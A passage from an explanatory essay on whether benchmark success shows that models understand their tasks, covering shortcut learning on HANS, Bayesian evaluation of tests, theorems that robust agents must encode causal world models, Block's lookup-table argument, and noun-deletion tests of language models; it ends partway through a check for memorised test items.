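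The study tested four models. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and BERT was first trained on a large amount of other text.

| Model | Ordinary test (MultiNLI) | HANS, rules give the right answer | HANS, word overlap misleads | HANS, subsequence misleads | HANS, constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
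| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would get about half of the misleading cases in HANS right. The scores near zero are more informative than scores near 50% would have been, because a model that follows the rule gets all of these cases wrong.

The sentences were somewhat hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy and three language experts 97%. But the workers did about as well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) as when it didn't (77%), so word overlap is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

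Ordinary test scores barely predict how a model will do on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But on HANS sentence pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

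The result still holds for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the model scores 84.6% on the ordinary test but 9.5% on examples where word overlap is misleading. The paper's method, which searches for shortcuts so that training can discourage them, raised the second score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

Newer language models can do much better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on HANS and four similar benchmarks. The models did poorly on HANS without worked examples in the prompt but improved sharply with even one. The researchers found almost no HANS items in the training data they searched.

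Word overlap still affects how newer models represent sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. The models often represented the original as closer to the sentence with shared words than to the paraphrase, though less often in their later layers. This doesn't show that the models would give wrong answers, since they may use other information to tell the sentences apart.

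Other shortcuts in language depend on grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" They then trained models on facts from several subject areas, giving each area its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly, but it still gave the same answers 93% of the time when the key words were replaced with their opposites. When the facts came in a pattern from another subject area, it got only 40% right. The pattern alone wasn't enough, since the model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time when the usual pattern was filled with random words.

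### From failure to doubt

The student who passes one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's is in much the same position as BERT. Grzankowski and colleagues use the case to reconstruct the argument from failure, which they call the "robustness strategy", in three steps:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
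2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. Confidence that the model has the capacity should therefore fall, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

The third step is to compare explanations. Memorizing answers would explain both the student's good results and the bad ones, while understanding arithmetic would explain only the good ones. But a model may also fail for another reason, such as the way it receives its input.

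Anyone who can tell what follows from a sentence should know that doctors visiting a lawyer doesn't mean the lawyer visited the doctors. BERT got 0% on such pairs in the original study, so it's hard to believe that it had mastered the task. But the strict word-overlap rule can't be the main explanation of its 84% on the ordinary test. The rule applies to only 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, or 0.6%, and if the test examples are similar, it doesn't apply to most of them either. BERT must have gotten most of its right answers in some other way, perhaps with looser versions of the rule, other shortcuts or some real knowledge of language.

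### From success to understanding

Many people infer understanding from broad success. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes someone deciding whether to trust a model that scores 95% on a benchmark for medical diagnosis. That person can't tell from the score alone whether the model is trustworthy or relies on superficial cues. The paper suggests asking, among other things, whether the model still succeeds when details change but the structure of the problem doesn't, and whether it succeeds on cases that are new in relevant ways.

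This is a sensible question, but a good answer to it doesn't prove understanding. The first of the three steps is that a model with the capacity will succeed broadly, which leaves open whether a model without it would too. To infer understanding from success, we also need the premise that no rival explanation predicts the same success.

McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fix their models by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100% in every category. BERT might have either learned how grammar affects meaning or memorized the templates.

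To tell these explanations apart, they retrained BERT several times, each time leaving some of the templates out, and tested it on the missing ones. The results were mixed:

- On pairs that swap subject and object, BERT scored 100%, up from 0% before the extra training.
- On pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the second sentence does follow, it fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers suspect that it had learned a new crude rule, that nothing follows from a passive sentence, because the extra data still included passive sentences with that answer.
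- On comparisons from another dataset, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, BERT got better at spotting when the second sentence didn't follow. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. In this case, the extra training included all the templates.

The perfect score therefore overstated what BERT had learned, although memorized templates can't explain all of the improvement.

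People also routinely infer each other's understanding from performance, and exams depend on this inference. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that it usually works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake.

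In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels each possible example as valid or not, $f^*$ is the correct interpretation, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set that rules out every human misunderstanding:

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

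The exam is also valid for language models if their possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$, are the same as people's, though it's enough that models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. If they can misunderstand it in other ways, a model could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still have the concept wrong.

To check whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But for concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but the logical point doesn't depend on the rates.

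Geirhos and colleagues draw a similar warning from an experiment on rats. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colors, despite their poor color vision, were actually smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, and advise researchers never to credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains what it does.

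### How much a pass should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that a model understands its task and $S$ the hypothesis that it relies on a particular shortcut, and suppose for now that one of the two must be true. After the model passes a test,

$$P(U \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid U)\,P(U) + P(\text{pass} \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

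Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a model that understands would pass a certain shifted test 90% of the time. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. If a model that uses the shortcut would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 82\%$$

If the shortcut would pass 80% of the time, the same result raises it only to

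$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 53\%$$

The model did equally well in both cases. What changed was how well its rival would have done.

Failing the first test also lowers the probability of understanding more, to 11%, compared with 33% for the second. If both hypotheses predict a pass equally well, as they roughly do on an ordinary test, passing leaves the probability at 50%, so it isn't evidence for the shortcut either. Such a test therefore can't support Morgan's Canon, though the canon may be good advice about what to assume before testing.

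The calculation so far assumes that we have thought of every rival explanation. Suppose instead that understanding has a probability of 50%, the known shortcut 40%, and some unknown shortcut 10%. A model using the unknown shortcut would pass the test 90% of the time, the same rate as a model that understands. A pass on the first test now raises the probability of understanding to 73%, not 82%. More tests of the same kind could eventually rule out the known shortcut, but the probability of understanding would never exceed about 83%. Each pass is equally likely under understanding and the unknown shortcut, so the odds between them would stay at five to one. To change those odds, researchers would need a test that a model using the unknown shortcut is likely to fail.

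### Tests that could expose a rival

A test is therefore good evidence of understanding only if a model that understands would probably pass it and a model that works in some other specific way would probably fail. Changing the inputs isn't enough, since even Miller and colleagues' nearest-neighbor classifiers did as well as predicted on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test.

Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good shifted test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. The third requirement helps researchers choose problems, but difficulty alone doesn't make a test informative about understanding. For example, models might struggle with images too blurry for anyone to read.

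Researchers can sometimes measure how well a system could do without understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing simple systems that lack the information a task is meant to require, such as one that answers questions about a film without access to the film. If that system does well, a model could also do well without understanding the film.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) checks its own benchmark in this way. In one task, a program's output appears piece by piece, and the model has to infer which of eight possible inputs produced it. The paper calculates the ideal answer at each point and compares it with the answers from simple methods. One method ignored the evidence and got further from the ideal as more of the output appeared. Another, which looked for the closest match, improved but never reached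 the ideal. A model that reached it couldn't be using either method.

A test can also record *how* a model fails. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions but may rely on irrelevant visual cues that accompanied each task in training. It pairs each instruction with a cue from a different task and reports both the success rate and a "shortcut rate", the share of attempts in which the robot tries to do the task that matches the cue. For example, a robot might be told to pick up a cup in a scene that always accompanied picking up a bowl in training. A robot that reaches for the bowl is probably following the cue, while one that reaches for the cup and drops it has understood the instruction well enough but failed to carry it out.

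Even a well-designed test supports only a limited conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating what one wants to infer from a score, listing the conditions that would make the inference valid, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the claim to fit the evidence. By this standard, a high score on HANS from a model that hadn't trained on the test's templates would be good evidence that the model doesn't rely on word overlap in sentences of that kind. To support the claim that the model understands English, researchers would have to test many other explanations for its performance.

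## The theorem that a robust agent must have learned a causal model

However many tests a model passes, it may have passed them all by using a shortcut nobody has noticed. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if a system makes good enough decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of its environment from those decisions alone. A shortcut that passed every test in the set would therefore have to contain the same information as a causal model. The result doesn't depend on the system's design or training.

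People often take an earlier result, the "good regulator theorem" that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. As Richens and Everitt point out, it proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be trivial.

### Causal networks, interventions and regret

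A causal Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects (with no loops), and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, or parents. The probability of any combination of values is the product of these terms:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_{i} P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have an infection. It causes inflammation in 80% of them, while 10% of the other patients have inflammation for other reasons. Overall, 24% of patients have inflammation (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%).

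We can predict what happens when someone sets a variable to a fixed value by deleting that variable's term from the product and keeping the others. If doctors eliminated inflammation in every patient, 20% would still have the infection. But if doctors merely observe that a patient has no inflammation, the chance of infection is only about 5%.

A network with the arrow reversed, from inflammation to infection, can fit the same patient records exactly. It predicts that eliminating inflammation would cut the infection rate to 5%. More records of the same kind could never show which network is right.

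The theorems use local interventions, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where the rule $f$ depends on no other variable. Examples are eliminating inflammation and adding a degree to every temperature reading. This restriction lets researchers describe the shifts without knowing the direction of the causal arrows. By contrast, making infection depend on inflammation would create a loop in a network where infection already causes inflammation.

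A mixture applies different interventions with different probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \sigma^*) = \sum_i p_i\, P(v \mid \sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

For example, giving a fully effective anti-inflammatory drug to a random 70% of the patients on a ward is a mixture of "eliminate inflammation" and "change nothing". Random noise in a thermometer is a mixture of many small additions to its reading.

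An agent, in this setting, is any system that makes a decision $D$ in order to increase an expected utility $U$. A classifier counts, since its decision is a label and its utility can be the negative of its loss. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives its decision for each set of observations. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

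Suppose a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a painkiller without knowing who has inflammation. Prescribing it gains 4 points for a patient with inflammation and loses 1 point for any other patient because of side effects. The painkiller doesn't affect the infection or the inflammation. In the ordinary population, prescribing gains 0.24 × 4 − 0.76 × 1 = 0.2 points per patient, so a doctor who never prescribes has a regret of 0.2.

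### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects its utility. This is true of the painkiller and of most classification, but not of a robot that moves objects. The second is that the best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is best for every possible distribution. They also assume that each variable has finitely many values, that the network includes all common causes, and that the observer knows the utility function.

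Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, and let $\pi_\sigma$ be the agent's policy under a shift $\sigma$. The theorems are as follows:

1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every shift in $\Sigma$, then in almost all environments its policies determine the network's arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility.
2. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate network. Each estimated probability $P'$ satisfies $|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$, where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The recovered network can omit weak arrows but never contains false ones.
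3. Conversely, anyone with the true network can work out an optimal policy for every shift. If each probability in the network is off by at most a small $\epsilon$, the resulting regret grows linearly in $\epsilon$.

"Almost all" excludes environments whose parameters happen to cancel out. For example, a variable might change how widely outcomes vary without changing the expected utility, so no decision would reveal it. If the parameters were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of such a coincidence would be zero.

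Together, the second and third theorems imply that having low regret under all these shifts is equivalent to having an approximate causal model. The third also applies to any other utility that depends on the same variables, so a model learned for one purpose would also work for others.

This equivalence limits what training data can achieve. The patient records are consistent with either causal direction, so no method trained on those records alone could guarantee low regret under every shift, unless it added assumptions about causes that happened to be right. Richens and Everitt describe this as a "hidden causal discovery problem" inside the task of adapting to new environments.

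### Recovering the model from an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the points at which an agent changes its mind. Take two interventions, A and B, that call for different decisions. Apply A with probability $q$ and B with probability $1-q$, and vary $q$ until the best decision changes. At that point the two decisions are equally good, so

$$q\,\Delta_A = (1-q)\,\Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the advantage of the better decision under A, and $\Delta_B$ is the advantage of the other decision under B. If the switch comes when A has probability 0.25 and B has 0.75, then $\Delta_A$ must be three times $\Delta_B$.

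In the hospital example, let A be "infect everyone" and B be "eliminate inflammation". Under B, withholding the painkiller is better by 1 point, which the observer knows from the utility function. If an optimal doctor switches at $q = 0.25$, prescribing must be better by 3 points under A. If the rate of inflammation is $p$, prescribing is better by $4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$ points. Setting this equal to 3 gives $p = 0.8$, so infection causes inflammation in 80% of patients.

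Two more switching points complete the model:

| Shift to measure | Mixed with | Probability of the measured shift at the switch | Better decision under the measured shift | Rate of inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infect everyone | No one has inflammation | 0.25 | Prescribe, by 3 points | 80% |
| Cure every infection | Everyone has inflammation | 0.89 | Withhold, by 0.5 points | 10% |
| Change nothing | No one has inflammation | 0.83 | Prescribe, by 0.2 points | 24% |

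The rate of inflammation differs between the first two rows, so infection must affect inflammation. If the arrow ran the other way, changing who has the infection would make no difference to the doctor's choice. The last row gives $0.8x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.24$, where $x$ is the infection rate, so $x$ is 20%. The observer has now recovered the whole network without examining any patients.

For larger networks, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backward through their causes. At each stage, they fix the variables off the path under study, so each switching point leaves only one unknown probability to solve for.

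Regret makes the switching points imprecise. A doctor whose regret can be as high as 0.1 might switch anywhere between $q = 0.225$ and $q = 0.275$, which puts the rate of inflammation under A between 73% and 89%. If regret is at most 0.01, the range narrows to 79.2–80.8%. When the ranges for two interventions overlap, the observer can't tell whether the variable has any effect, and so can miss weak arrows.

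Richens and Everitt tested this method in a simulation of 1,000 random environments. Each had a choice between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The agent chose at random whenever both options were within its regret bound, and otherwise chose the better one. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

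The simulation shows that the method works even for agents with fairly high regret, at least in very small environments. But the agents were programmed to meet a regret bound, so the simulation doesn't show that trained neural networks meet the theorem's conditions.

### What the agent has to withstand

The theorem applies only to an agent that does well under interventions on every variable that affects its utility, including variables it can't observe, and under mixtures of those interventions in all proportions. Real tests sample only a few shifts. For example, Saxena and colleagues' 133 image settings changed how a picture looked but not the causes of what it showed.

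An agent that faces fewer shifts can be robust to them with much less causal knowledge. Suppose the doctor only faces mixtures of "everyone has inflammation" and "no one has inflammation". The best policy is to prescribe whenever the first has a probability above 20%, and this policy contains no information about infections. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

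The agent also receives a description of the shift. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor who moves to a new ward knows what treatment the patients there have had. Richens and Everitt argue that the result is still relevant to real systems, which usually have to work out for themselves what has changed. Knowing the shift only makes the task easier, since an agent that performs well without the description could ignore it. An agent facing an unknown shift therefore needs all the knowledge it would need if the shift were known.

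The reply is logically sound, but there may be no such agents. A doctor who sees no symptoms and doesn't know whether everyone or no one has inflammation will lose either 4 points or 1 point per patient in one of the two cases. No policy has low regret in both cases, so the theorem is true but applies to no agent in this situation. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to plan when the shift is unknown. The agent keeps probabilities for both the current state and the shift that has occurred, and updates them together. Because this method starts from a causal model, it shows how an agent could use one but doesn't show that every robust agent must have one.

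An agent can also cope with unknown shifts by taking measurements. A doctor could check the rate of inflammation in each new ward and prescribe if it exceeded 20%. This would be optimal under every intervention, and an observer who watched the doctor in enough wards could reconstruct the full network. But the doctor would have learned only a threshold, and the rest of the information needed to reconstruct the network would have come from measurements in the wards.

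Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by limiting their claim about what agents have learned to agents that adapt without retraining in the new environment. For systems that also learn from new data, they conclude only that the old and new data together must determine the causal model. Anyone applying the theorem to a model that adjusts to examples in its prompt would need to distinguish the two cases.

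### What "learned" means

An agent has learned a causal model, in the theorem's sense, if its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. This means that an observer could use the policy to answer any question that the causal model could be used to answer. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions. A table listing the doctor's best choice for every mixture would qualify, because an observer could work out the 20%, 80% and 10% from the points where the best choice changes, even though the table lists no causes.

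The later paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem and notes that such a result shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also explicitly declines to draw any deeper conclusion about what the agent knows.

The theorem therefore supports the causal reading of understanding only if having the causal information is enough to count as understanding, and it doesn't settle the mechanistic reading. A table that stores a separate answer for each of many shifts would take far more space than a small network from which the answers can be computed. A real system is therefore unlikely to use a table, but the proof doesn't address efficiency.

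The observer also has to decide which variables to include, know the utility function and be able to specify interventions on the hidden variables. The resulting causal model uses the observer's variables, which could be quite different from the agent's own internal categories.

### Which subpopulation shifts count as interventions

Richens and Everitt say that some shifts aren't naturally interventions, including selection bias, where the way people enter a dataset depends on their characteristics. Subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups, often results from selection, so it isn't obvious how much of it their theorem covers.

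It covers the change straightforwardly when the group is a variable in the network and no other variable there affects it. Suppose age affects illness and nothing in the network affects age. A hospital where half the patients are children is then an equal mixture of "make the patient a child" and "make the patient an adult". This is the kind of change Koh and colleagues' definition describes.

The Waterbirds dataset also fits. Choosing each background with a coin flip breaks the link between bird and background. This is an equal mixture of "set the background to water" and "set the background to land", and it leaves the birds unchanged.

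Selecting on an effect, however, produces a different population from intervening on it. If a hospital admits only patients with inflammation, 67% of its patients have the infection, because inflammation is evidence of infection. *Causing* inflammation in everyone would leave the infection rate at 20%.

Mixtures can produce any distribution over the network's variables, including this one. The mixture would give 67% of patients both conditions and the other 33% inflammation alone. But this description gives the agent the infection rate, which it would otherwise have to work out from the hospital's admission policy. An agent could handle the mixture perfectly and still misjudge the infection rate when given only the policy.

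### Is the argument circular?

Interpretability researchers sometimes look for a world model inside a network by altering what seems to be its representation of the world and checking whether its behavior changes to match. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues argue that this check assumes the agent has low regret when someone intervenes and so, by the 2024 theorem, that it already has a causal model. Using the check to prove that the agent has such a model therefore "risks circular reasoning".

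They don't direct this warning at the 2024 theorem, but a critic could. If low regret under all interventions is equivalent to having a causal model, then assuming that an agent has low regret seems to amount to assuming that it has a causal model.

Both papers offer good replies. Richens and colleagues argue that assuming competence is more defensible than assuming a world model, because researchers can measure competence. Richens and Everitt add that the two problems look quite different, so proving them equivalent is informative. They also took care not to assume that agents reason causally. Earlier work on transferring knowledge between environments had shown when learners need causal knowledge if all their assumptions are about causal structure. Deep learning systems rely on many other assumptions, and the 2024 theorem covers those systems too.

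These replies successfully defend the proof. Every valid proof draws out what its premises already imply, and a premise about decisions is easier to check than one about knowledge. The circularity is a more serious problem for anyone applying the theorem. No one can measure regret under all mixtures of interventions, so a researcher must test some and assume that the agent would do as well on the rest. If the main reason for assuming this is that the agent seems to have a causal model, the theorem adds no support for the claim that it has one.

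### Agents that act on their environment

The restriction to decisions that don't change the environment excluded most robots and software agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, such as when an industrial robot moves around a plant and transforms products. They also give conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

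Richens and colleagues changed the kind of robustness instead. Their agent stays in one environment but has to achieve many different goals. The environment has a finite set of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth up to $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, its policy determines every transition probability $P$ to within

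$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door works 30% of the time. The observer offers it two goals, to succeed in at most $r$ of its next 100 attempts or to succeed in more than $r$. A capable agent switches from the second goal to the first when $r$ reaches about 30, so the observer can infer the probability from the value of $r$ at the switch. For a transition probability of 30%, a maximum depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula limits the error to 6.8 percentage points.

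This result depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the models their method recovered were still accurate on average if the agents did well on most long goals.

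Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If a robot's state includes both infection and inflammation, measured at the same moment, the robot can plan for any goal using only the probabilities of moving from one combined state to the next. Those probabilities almost never reveal which condition causes the other. The 2025 theorem therefore yields a model that predicts the effects of the agent's own actions but not necessarily a full causal model.

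### Chance, memory and partial observation

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, provided $\delta$ is below one half. For agents that don't randomize, it also shows that goals with only two alternative ways to succeed are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be able to achieve.

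In the extension to partial observation, the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. In the proof, moving at random after the first action is optimal, and the agent only needs to judge which outcome is more likely. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe. For example, when every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer can't recover them from the policy.

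*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with a limit on average regret over a set of tests, which is closer to what benchmarks measure. It also proves that agents with partial observations need memory. Suppose two patients look the same today, but their histories give one an 80% chance of recovering and the other a 20% chance. An agent that remembers the histories can predict each patient's outcome correctly 80% of the time. An agent that has forgotten them must treat the patients alike, and will be right only half the time on average.

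Nayebi stresses that the tests determine what an agent must represent. If no test depends on a distinction, good performance can't show that the agent makes it. Even if an agent performs optimally on the paper's tests of a fully observed environment, an observer generally can't recover what would have happened in a particular case had the agent acted differently, though they can recover what would happen on average if it took a given action.

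### Models that are accurate only in places

A guarantee that covers every goal may be too strong for any real agent to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any $\delta$ below 1, a suboptimal policy without memory or randomness violates the bound on some goal, perhaps a very long one. The 2025 theorem can still apply up to a fixed depth, but a single part of the environment that the agent understands badly may be enough to make its guarantee useless.

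Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. At a depth of 100, their bound on the error averaged 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the 2025 theorem. But the tester must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it, so the procedure can confirm that an agent's model is right about a particular transition but can't reveal how an unfamiliar environment works.

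They tried it on an agent in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took nearly the shortest route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, its behavior fits a false model of the environment in which the same actions would have been sensible. An observer can't tell from behavior alone whether the agent has the wrong model or has the right one and plans badly.

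## How a model can be robust without understanding the task

A table of stored decisions could satisfy the theorem about causal models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block based an argument on a similar table of stored conversations. Real models are far too small to hold such a table, but they can be robust without understanding the task in other ways, some of which experiments can detect.

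### Block's table of conversations

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is huge but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every such conversation in which the second speaker's lines make sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches this list for conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with all three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on for the hour.

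The machine would handle rewordings, trick questions and changes of subject. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began. He compares it to someone who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on the processing behind the behavior, so even perfect behavior doesn't guarantee it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes.

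Given Block's argument, anyone who holds the behavioral reading of understanding must either accept that the machine understands English or add a condition about what goes on inside it. The argument is weaker against the idea that success on *unseen* inputs indicates understanding. The machine never receives an unseen input, because its list already covers everything a person could type in the hour.

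We can also learn little from the argument about any model that could exist. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at $10^{15}$, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences an hour. That gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Stuart Shieber, 2015) reports a calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and transmitting information, that a memorizing machine could pass a conversation test only if the test lasted no more than a few seconds.

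A trained network can store much less than physics allows. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which isn't enough to store even a one-bit reply to each of Block's $10^{15}$ opening sentences. If the model answers most of them sensibly, it must be using rules that each cover many sentences.

Those rules could still be the wrong ones. Block suggests saving memory by combining a smaller list with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Such tricks need very little memory and work on sentences the programmer never considered. So a model with limited memory can't owe broad success to Block's table, but it could still be using shortcuts.

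### Answering without the nouns

A shortcut keeps working under any change that leaves the cue it relies on in place. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for such cues by deleting words that a person would need to do the task. They used MultiNLI and ANLI, two datasets for the same task that pair a premise with a hypothesis. People wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer superficial cues.

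The main test deleted every noun from both sentences, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" became "The visited the". Earlier work had found that people struggle to label many of these damaged items, or can't label them at all. A model that depends on the meaning of the sentences should therefore lose most of its accuracy. Steady accuracy on this test counts against understanding, unlike in tests where the change preserves the correct answer.

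Someone who guesses among the three answers (follows, contradicts or neither) will be right a third of the time, so the researchers measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the damaged ones, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained on MultiNLI, scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% without nouns. It therefore retained

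$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72\%$$

The large language models needed a further correction, because damaged sentences pushed many of them toward a single answer. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of the MultiNLI items. Where the researchers could obtain a model's score for each answer, they subtracted that answer's average score over all items, then picked the answer with the highest result. This correction raised the share of above-chance performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

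| Model | Retained on MultiNLI without nouns | Retained on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly retained 36–72% on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Since the same deletion had such different effects on the two datasets, results from MultiNLI alone would reflect the dataset as much as the models.

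Grok 4.7 was the exception and retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But it is only one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction for favored answers, so it isn't clear whether reasoning models in general differ from the others.

#### Did the models remember the items?

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognized damaged items from their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in three ways:

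- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. When it couldn't copy the word from elsewhere in the item, it succeeded about as often on ANLI (27–34%) as on MultiNLI (29%).
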